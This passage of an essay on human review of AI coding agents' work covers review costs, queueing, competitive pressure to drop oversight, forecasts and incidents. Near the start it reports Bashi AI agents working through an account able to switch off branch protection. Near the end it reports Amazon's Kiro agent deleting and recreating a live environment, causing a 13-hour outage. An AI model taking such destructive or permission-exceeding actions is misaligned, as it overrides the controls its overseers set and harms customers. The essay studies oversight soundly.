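When one developer directs many agents, the first thing to run short is time to check their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests from developers who ran fleets of agents, the share was below 30%.

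Reviewers need more information than the changed lines. An engineer at Bashi AI ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. For the billing fix, the reviewer needs a way to simulate a slow payment and must know enough about payments to try it.

A reviewer's objection must also be able to stop a change from merging. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone correct a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the correction. The engineer should have stated the condition in a formal request for changes. The agents at Bashi AI also worked through an account that could change branch protection, so they could switch off the rule meant to restrain them.

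Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals that people give through accounts no agent can use, and allowing only people to change the protection settings. The company had not yet tried these measures when Manji wrote the audit.

Even a reviewer with all of this will miss some errors. The advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had ample skill for short Python tasks but still failed to fix 43% of the silent defects.

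### Watching instead of approving

Some developers would answer that people shouldn't be approving every step. Many respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved actions without looking closely. Someone who does that, or who accepts 93% of approval prompts, may contribute less than someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong, as many experienced Claude Code users do.

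*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that they also try to prevent errors before the agent starts. A count of approvals would miss this kind of supervision. Activity is a poor measure of supervision anyway. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking.

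But Bainbridge thought people could not sustain the job of watching. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked, and another did something else and came back only to inspect the result. People can't interrupt an agent they aren't watching, and even an attentive watcher needs some sign of trouble. A billing service that creates a new key for each attempt may give no sign until a customer complains.

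Watching can catch an agent that has misunderstood the request or started editing the wrong files, but it is much less suited to catching a silent fault, which somebody has to look for by testing a requirement. None of these studies compared watching with approving on the same work, so the reply remains unproved. It is a better argument against prompts for every command than against review before the merge. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers, whose most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. A team could drop most of the prompts and spend the time saved on one unhurried review of the billing change.

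## What a human check costs and what it saves

A careful review of the billing fix might take an engineer half an hour, during which the service keeps charging some customers twice. The review benefits the company only if the change contains a serious fault and the reviewer finds it. A short formula can compare that benefit with the engineer's time and the continued double charges.

### When a review pays

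A review pays for itself when

q × p × L > c + w

On the left, p is the chance that a change still contains a serious fault after the automated checks, q is the chance that the reviewer finds it, and L is the loss the company avoids by catching it before the merge. On the right, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and w is the cost of the delay.

Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious fault and reviewers find half of those faults, a rate between the 39% for all participants in *Looks Fine to Me* and the 57% for advanced programmers. Suppose also that each review takes half an hour of an engineer's time, which costs $50, and causes a delay that costs $10. Reviewers then catch one serious fault in every 200 changes, at a cost of 200 × $60, or $12,000. Review saves money if the average serious fault would cost the company more than $12,000. If better models cut the share of faulty changes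 to 0.2%, reviewers catch one fault in every 1,000 changes, and the threshold rises to $60,000.

| Case | Changes with a serious fault | Faults the reviewer finds | Review pays above a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | $12,000 |
| Second reviewer, after the first has caught half | 0.5% | 50% | $24,000 |
| Better models | 0.2% | 50% | $60,000 |
| Better models whose remaining faults are harder to see | 0.2% | 25% | $120,000 |

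If 5,000 customers are double-charged and each double charge costs the company $15 in fees and support, the loss is $75,000. To avoid that loss, one reviewer is worth paying for in every case but the last. A broken invoice layout that costs $2,000 to fix doesn't justify a reviewer in any of these cases.

L is lower when a change is easy to reverse. Suppose a staged release exposes 90% of such billing faults after 100 customers have paid twice. Those faults cost $1,500 each, while the other 10% spread to every customer and cost $75,000 each. The average loss falls to $8,850, and review no longer pays even in the starting case. If the staged release exposes only half of the faults, the average loss is $38,250 and review pays again, at least until the models improve. The case for a human reviewer depends heavily on how soon the company would notice a fault without one. Wrong tax figures and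 security holes can stay hidden for months, so being able to revert them does little to lower L.

Sorting changes by risk helps even more. Suppose 0.2% of all changes are faulty, and a classifier can pick out a tenth of the changes that contains 80% of the faults. In that tenth, 1.6% of changes are faulty, and review pays for itself if a fault would cost more than $7,500. For the other changes, a fault would have to cost more than $270,000. A company with such a classifier could justify reviewing the risky tenth carefully and skipping human review for the rest, though it would have to accept the fifth of the faults that the classifier misses.

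### What the formula leaves out

L is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one serious fault in 1,000 costs $50 million and the others cost $2,000 each, L is about $52,000. But a company with 20 serious faults a year would expect to wait 50 years for a $50 million fault, and until then it would estimate L at $2,000 from its own records. A loss that could bankrupt the company also deserves more weight than an average gives it.

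The formula counts only the company's losses, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. It also treats q as fixed, although q is lower when the reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as the writer.

Reading a change also teaches the reviewer something. Suppose that knowledge has a one-in-ten chance of later saving somebody four hours of work during an outage. At $100 an hour, that is worth $40 per review, so finding faults has to cover only the remaining $20 of the review's cost. The threshold in the starting case then drops by a factor of three, from $12,000 to $4,000. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit. Most companies in LeadDev's survey couldn't estimate p or L either, because they didn't track production defects.

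### When reviewers fall behind

The cost of delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest queueing formula, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). The formula treats the team as a single reviewer who takes changes in order, with arrivals and review times that vary at random. The table assumes that the team can review 50 changes a day and that each day of waiting costs $100 per change.

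| Changes arriving per day | Average time per change | Cost of delay | Review pays above a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 day | $10 | $12,000 |
| 45 | 0.2 day | $20 | $14,000 |
| 48 | 0.5 day | $50 | $20,000 |
| 49 | 1 day | $100 | $30,000 |
| More than 50 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | No stable figure |

When arrivals rise 20%, from 40 to 48 changes a day, the average change takes five times as long. Above 50 a day, the backlog never clears. At 55, it grows by about 100 changes every 20 working days.

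If coding agents double the changes arriving for review from 40 to 80 a day, the team must be able to review 90 a day to bring the delay back to 0.1 day. It could spend 80% more time reviewing, or cut each review from 30 minutes to about 17. It could also let 40 changes a day skip review. Skipping is the quickest remedy and takes the least effort in the short run, and it shortens the delay for every change still reviewed.

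### A company that ordered output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limits on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's monthly output after they began using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

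Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The company doesn't seem to have hit its target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

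The company's total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
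| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company handled its review queue in three ways. More people reviewed, many changes skipped human review, and much of the remaining review was probably quicker. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Silent approvals may be the worst bargain of the three, because a cheap check can be poorer value than an expensive one if it finds almost nothing. If a glance costs $5 of an engineer's time, waiting for review costs another $10, and the glance finds 5% of serious faults, the review pays for itself only when a serious fault would cost more than $30,000. A careful half-hour review pays for itself above $12,000. The 5% is a guess, and some silent approvals surely follow a close reading.

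Waiting times also rose and fell with the queue. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell. For changes that received a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure recovered because more changes bypassed the slow queue for human review.

Meanwhile, writing code had become cheap. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. The $19 excludes the developer's own time, but it is well under the $50 that half an hour of review would cost at the rate assumed above.

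Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had caught few of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones, or the code itself improved. The data can't separate these explanations. They also don't show whether the company dropped human review mainly for low-risk changes, as it should under the formula, or wherever reviewers were overloaded. The researchers acknowledge that reverts are a coarse measure of quality, and that the gains at a company this favorable to AI are an upper bound.

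### More code than releases

Review is one of several places where extra code can pile up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six stages, from lines of code to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have used AI privately. To test the method, they applied it to two products without AI. Adopting GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on the number of commits (saved sets of changes), but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a packaging tool.

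The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The agents in the right-hand column work alongside a developer who supervises them.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, the tools raised commits by as much as 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Only the figures for commits and projects include agents that work unsupervised.

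Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review and coordination. How much of a gain reaches the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as extra code, can make up for a lack of another, such as review. At zero, the two inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier substitution. The autocomplete results fit a value of about 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the work that follows. If people's work at the later stages stayed the same, by their formula even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%, and releases, five stages on, by about 9%.

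Those limits come from fitting a stylized model to one tool from 2022. Agents have already exceeded the second limit by taking over some of the later stages. Unsupervised agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the finished product as the tools improve.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A developer who writes three times as much code may put more into each release without releasing more often. The study covers only public projects. Most developers had no releases before adoption, so the comparison of releases excludes them.

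Customers can be a bottleneck as well, and removing human review would not help an app that nobody wants or can find. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

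The model also assumes part of its conclusion, because it gives an agent's work no value until a person reviews it, unless that stage is fully automated. Yet the company with the doubled target merged many pull requests that no person had reviewed, and these evidently had some value.

### How far reliability has come

Whether reviewers remain a bottleneck depends on how often agents' work is good enough to use unchecked. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, including game development, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

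In October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that part of that rise came from better software around the models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

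This is very fast progress, but the cost formula depends on the failure rate, which fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. With a $60 check that finds half of the failures, that raises the threshold for checking only from $123 to $204, about the price of the median project. A much smaller improvement, from 99% success to 99.8%, raises it by $48,000. A client would be unwise to stop checking at a 41% success rate, and most of the savings from dropping the check would come with the last percentage point or so of improvement.

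The 58.7% is not an estimate of p for the billing service. The index leaves out server-side programming, because its evaluators couldn't easily judge such work on a web page. It also counts any project that falls short of the professional's, whereas p covers only serious faults that the automated checks have missed. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are fairly self-contained and well defined, with the client's requirements already settled, so high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

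### Does the bottleneck stay human?

Economists have an argument for why the last human tasks in a process become more valuable. It builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of work in which every task must go right. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to automation. In its model, the quality of the whole equals the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest.

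Suppose a software change takes five tasks, including writing the specification, and people get each of them right 90% of the time. All five go right in 59% of cases. If people get the specification right 95% of the time instead, that figure rises by 3.3 points. If machines do the other four tasks at 99%, the same improvement in the specification adds 4.8 points, because the other tasks are less likely to fail. Gans and Goldfarb find that this effect can raise workers' earnings after partial automation.

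The same multiplication also makes automating the last task more attractive. A machine that wrote specifications at 99% would add 5.9 points before the other tasks were automated and 8.6 points afterwards. The theory therefore suggests that the remaining human work will gain value for a time, but gives no reason to expect people to keep doing it once a machine does it better.

The O-ring argument also fits specification better than review, because a wrong specification spoils the result however good the code is, while a careless review of sound code does no harm. In the cost formula, the value of a review is q × p × L, which shrinks as agents get better. Better agents therefore make reviewers less valuable, unless the increase in the number or size of changes outweighs the fall in faults.

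The company with the doubled target provides a partial test of the theory. If people had put the time they saved on coding into the remaining tasks, careful reviews should have become more common, but the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month. AI-written changes did receive about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size, which slightly supports the theory. Still, the developers seem to have used most of the time they saved to produce more changes.

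Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation can come in jumps, with several tasks switching together even though the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result with a theory of "chains", runs of neighboring steps that AI carries out in full. Its evidence suggests that AI is more likely to do a step if it already does the one next to it. Agents now write and test code, and programs release it. Human review sits between these automated steps, so it is an obvious candidate to be automated next. A company might therefore keep its reviewers for years and then drop most of them at once.

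Human work can also continue but require less skill. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's EIG essay explaining the theory to general readers, warns that wages and employment can move in opposite directions. A company might employ more people to confirm a model's verdicts but pay them less than it paid the engineers who used to read the code.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) puts verification at the center of its theory of an economy run largely by AI agents. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Some work, such as a new invoice layout that anyone can look at, stays cheap to do and affordable to check, while other work, perhaps a rewrite of the whole payment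 engine, becomes cheap to do but too expensive to check.

Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, unstable, so this may not guarantee people a role as verifiers. They share Bainbridge's concern that people who never do the routine work won't acquire the skill to check it. Meanwhile, senior experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. The Claude Code team does something similar when it turns past incidents into test cases, and the OpenAI engineers who wrote down their preferences as rules did too.

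At the company with the doubled target, human review fell from 89% to 68%, which fits the theory's prediction that output will grow faster than verification. The theory's weakest assumption, at least for software, is that the cost of verifying must follow the cost of human time. Once a person has chosen the right statement to prove, a proof checker can verify 600,000 lines that nobody reads. This differs from having one AI check another, which Catalini and colleagues would object to because shared blind spots produce false confidence.

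They also argue that releasing unverified work becomes rational for each company while the risk builds up for everyone. Suppose a serious fault in the billing service would cost the company $8,000 and its customers another $20,000 that they never recover. At the cost formula's starting rates, a $60 review would save the company only $40 on average, so the company drops the review. The average saving would be $140 if the customers' losses were included.

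## Competition and the case for full automation

A company might stop reviewing its billing changes because its customers would bear most of the losses. Competition can push it to stop even when it would rather keep its reviewers. If a rival ships sooner because no person reads its changes, the company may lose customers every day it waits for review.

### Two companies and one slow check

Suppose two companies sell similar billing software, and each earns $10 million a year before the costs of review and faults. Reviewing every change costs a company $1 million a year. Dropping review saves that money but lets through extra faults that cost it $2 million. If only one company drops review, it ships sooner and takes $3 million of profit from the other.

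| Profit in a year | Second company keeps review | Second company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps review | $9 million each | First $6 million, second $11 million |
| First company drops review | First $11 million, second $6 million | $8 million each |

Each company earns $2 million more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $9 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in one without being reckless.

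A company gains by dropping review as long as the extra faults cost it less than $4 million, which is the cost of review plus the extra profit from moving faster. If both companies drop review, they end up worse off only if the faults cost each of them more than the $1 million it saves on review. The next table shows what a company earns, in millions of dollars, by keeping or dropping review when one amount changes at a time.

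| Change | If the rival keeps review | If the rival drops review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep 9, drop 11 | Keep 6, drop 8 | Both drop |
| Faults cost the company $5 million | Keep 9, drop 8 | Keep 6, drop 5 | Both keep |
| Customers who demand review cancel the gain from speed | Keep 9, drop 8 | Keep 9, drop 8 | Both keep |
| Faster review cuts the gain from speed to $0.5 million | Keep 9, drop 8.5 | Keep 8.5, drop 8 | Both keep |
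| Better agents cut the cost of faults to $0.5 million | Keep 9, drop 12.5 | Keep 6, drop 9.5 | Both drop and earn more |

Faults might cost the company $5 million because a court makes it pay for its customers' losses, or because the failures themselves are expensive. A company that has never had an expensive failure may underestimate that cost and drop review anyway. In the last row, the companies face no dilemma, although customers could still lose if they bear part of the harm.

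Customers who demand review can protect it only if they can tell whether it happened. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the control itself. If customers couldn't tell, the dilemma would return, because in the third row a company that recorded approvals without reading the code would keep its demanding customers, ship as fast as a company without reviewers and earn about $11 million against a careful rival.

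AI developers describe a similar problem in their own industry. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems openly call the pace of progress too fast, but say that no single company could slow it. Companies caught in this dilemma would say so, but so would a company that wanted an excuse to keep going.

### Why the pressure grows as agents improve

In 2016, long before coding agents were in common use, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems able to act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise. The essay answers a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to advice, as a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

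Part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. As agents write code faster, removing human review therefore saves a larger share of the remaining time. If an engineer takes eight hours to write a fix and review takes two hours, including the wait, dropping review makes the whole process 1.25 times as fast. If an agent writes the fix in half an hour, dropping the same review makes the process five times as fast.

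Gwern adds that people can become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Code review carries less of this risk because a reviewer who refuses a change usually only delays it, though one who asks for a bad edit can make sound code worse.

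The essay's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to try and learn from the result. A coding agent, for example, can check whether its fix works only if it may run the tests. This is a good reason not to require approval for every test run. It is a much weaker reason to drop approval for merging, because an agent can experiment freely in a sandbox and still wait for a person's approval before its code is merged. Gwern's contrast between tools and agents hardly allows for this arrangement.

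Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

Companies may also weaken human review before agents are ready to replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that when people expect machines to take over a task, companies and workers invest less in learning it. A software company that expects to need few engineers in five years has little reason to train junior ones now. In five years it would then have fewer people who could find faults, so human review would catch fewer of them and be less worthwhile.

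### Whether companies have a choice

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, take the argument furthest. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a "false choice". In their example, a person with better cleaning equipment still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that anyone who settles for assistance will eventually lose to competitors who automate fully.

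Barnett and colleagues support this with the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, which suggests that an invention arrives once its prerequisites exist, regardless of who makes it. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues compare AI to nuclear weapons because they expect its economic advantages to be too large to give up.

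This history shows that people rarely manage to forgo a useful technology, but a rule about merges only governs how they use one. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". A company can adopt the best agent available and still require a person to approve changes to billing. *Human agency at stake* makes a related reply, accepting that automation is inevitable but arguing that technological development can lead to different outcomes. The example of the room also leaves out the step of deciding what the result should be. Everyone roughly agrees on what a clean room is, but somebody has to decide whether the billing fix should include refunds.

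Mechanize also stands to profit if others accept its conclusion. Dyos reports in Fortune that investors and companies looking to save money have welcomed such startups, while policy experts and economists have criticized them over the prospect of mass unemployment. The blogger Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, thinks the founders' plan follows from their beliefs, but he rejects those beliefs, including the claims that highly capable AI is relatively far off and that the problems it brings will be easy to solve.

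Kulveit and colleagues agree with much of Mechanize's prediction but regard the outcome as a catastrophe. They expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete. They also argue that companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

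If that happens, liability can't be relied on to reverse the payoffs. A law that raises the cost of faults from $2 million to $5 million protects review only while it stays in force, and both companies in the table might lobby against it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives some historical evidence on the other side. It describes races to the bottom on safety among American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mines and early aviation companies. They argue that these races ended once regulation made the companies, rather than others, bear the cost of poor safety. This change corresponds to moving from the first row of the payoff table to the second.

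Wealthy companies in these industries also had an interest in weak rules, so industry influence does not always prevent regulation. But these industries depended on human workers, who could strike and vote, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that kind of leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The much larger claim that people will permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state depends on this assumption, but the mechanism in the payoff table does not, because it can already work with today's agents.

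### Keeping control without approving everything

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern about the weakest form of human control, in which a person must approve every action. They write that usually either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe one that skips approval. But they deny that full automation is the only alternative. People can audit a system before release, monitor it while it runs, limit its access, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when a measure passes a set limit.

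Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from manual tasks to supervising machines and checking quality. They think that the market will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation should cover the rest. They acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the risks to discourage them.

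In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer takes a similar view of approvals, comparing them to the 1865 British rules that held cars to walking speed. Palmer argues that having a person check every decision in real time removes the benefit of fast analysis. Palmer would build competence, independence and authority into the oversight system as a whole, and rely on testing, live monitoring and circuit breakers.

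This is a strong case for controlling agents, but a weaker case for having humans do it. A program can operate a circuit breaker, and a second model can check an agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If these methods make agents reliable enough, removing the people will no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Competition also discourages only the errors that hurt the company. The double charges would probably bring complaints within days, but a security hole that nobody has found costs the company nothing yet.

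The dispute is partly about how far ahead each side looks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that engineers will move from writing code to planning, testing and oversight, but they expect machines to eventually take over those tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. *AI is not normal technology* challenges them on this point, granting that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035 but arguing that AI may still transform human life more than any earlier technology.

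### The case for not building fully autonomous agents

Predictions about competition don't settle whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should. They compared the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy across values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. Some benefits, including usefulness and flexibility, can grow with autonomy, but the risks grow too, because errors accumulate over many steps and the agent can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

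The step to the top level matters most for security. At the lower levels, developers decide which functions the agent can call, so they can block dangerous ones. An agent that writes and runs new code can get around those limits in ways the developers never thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people caught the error by comparing separate warning systems. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy and recommend systems that keep some human control.

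The paper defines full autonomy in two ways, which classify coding agents differently. The text defines it as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. Almost every coding agent is already fully autonomous by the table's standard, even one that works in a sandbox and needs two people's approval to merge. That agent is only semi-autonomous under the text's definition. The paper's argument is much more persuasive with the text's definition, which would still rule out an agent that can change its own permissions or switch off branch protection.

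The claim that more human control means less risk also conflicts with some later evidence. In Anthropic's trial, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers refused. Giving that decision to a model reduced the human role and, at least in the trial, the danger. The missile alarm was different because it was rare, the possible loss was enormous, and the people involved had independent evidence to check. A reviewer who tests the billing fix against a simulated slow payment also has such evidence, unlike a user who glances at a command.

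Barnett and colleagues would reply that if careful developers abstain, others will build the agents anyway. Mitchell and colleagues can answer that this is a reason for a rule that binds every competitor, since such a rule removes the advantage of building the agents while others abstain.

### Signs of the pressure

The payoff table shows what companies might do, and some evidence suggests that they do face this pressure. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output did not tell them to drop human review, yet a growing share of changes went through without it.

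The measures that managers choose can have the same effect as a target. In June 2026, Anthropic published advice from Fiona Fung, director of engineering for Claude Code, who recommends that every engineering leader track three numbers: how quickly new staff become productive, how long a pull request takes, and how many commits Claude assisted with. Fung warns against mistaking throughput for success and wants human experts to review legal risk and security-sensitive code. But none of the three numbers counts faults, so a manager who relies on them will see the time that review adds but not the faults it prevents.

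Job cuts are harder to interpret. A company might dismiss people who wrote code and keep those who review it, or blame agents for cuts it wanted to make anyway. Cuts can still undermine review without a change of policy. In the earlier queueing example, a team that could review 50 changes a day and received 40 had a short queue. Dismissing a fifth of the reviewers would cut capacity to 40 a day, and the queue would grow without limit.

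Vendors that charge by usage have their own reason to reduce interruptions, since they earn nothing while an agent waits for a person. Heavy users such as StrongDM's team spend a great deal. The incentive is weaker under a flat subscription, where extra use costs the vendor money unless the customer moves to a more expensive plan.

Some of Anthropic's recent product changes, such as making auto mode the default, are consistent with this incentive. They don't prove that revenue was the motive, because users also dislike interruptions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives both business sense and user demand as reasons AI companies build agents.

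Vendors also sell to large organizations that want to keep people involved. GitHub lets administrators forbid Copilot's approvals, and Claude Code still starts with manual approval under its health-privacy configuration. Vendors probably offer these settings because some important customers care about them.

Many of those customers need proof of separation of duties, which a recorded approval has long provided. That requirement is enough to keep the approval step in place, but it does much less to ensure that reviewers read the code, as the agents' approvals at Bashi AI showed. A customer who wanted actual scrutiny would have to ask for stronger evidence, such as how many planted faults the reviewers caught.

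### How soon the question becomes acute

If agents improve quickly, companies will face this pressure before they have measured whether their reviews work. The forecasting group AI Futures Project now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

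AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) similarly defines an "automated coder" as AI that a leading developer would lay off all its software engineers to keep. Both definitions compare the value of the AI with the value of the people. A company could have AI that meets either definition and still employ engineers to approve merges, so neither forecast gives a date for the end of human review.

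The November forecast relies heavily on METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI now accounts for around 80% of the speedup. Together, these figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Both figures are uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the total ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from almost nothing to about 2.5 times. METR attributed little of the speed-up to faster growth in computing power, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that judgment.

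The group's earlier forecasts give mixed reasons for confidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. At that time Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast could move again, since it moved this far in three months.

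Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly even if AI keeps improving quickly, because people must change their habits, and organizations and laws must adapt. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in 2025 that they expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

Evidence from software development already partly supports each side. At Anthropic, daily merges rose more than tenfold in four months. But in LeadDev's survey, a large majority of respondents said that people at their organizations still reviewed most or all AI-generated code.

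Even Erdil and colleagues, who want to automate the whole profession, think that may happen "at a surprisingly late point", after AI has taken over much other office work. Developers can easily train a model on whether its code passes existing tests, but they find it much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether an early decision will be hard to reverse. When Erdil and colleagues wrote in May 2025, they thought engineers had to keep agents "on a very short leash". Many engineers no longer supervise agents that closely, but the grading problem has changed less, and it concerns the same judgments that a company would want from an experienced reviewer.

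## Incidents and the limits set after them

Competition pushes companies to drop human checks, but a costly failure can lead them to restrict agents. After an outage, managers know what a serious fault costs. Following incidents in 2025 and 2026, companies tried requiring a person's approval, narrowing what agents may do, isolating them from live systems, and having software monitor them.

### The deleted environment at AWS

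In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran.

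Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

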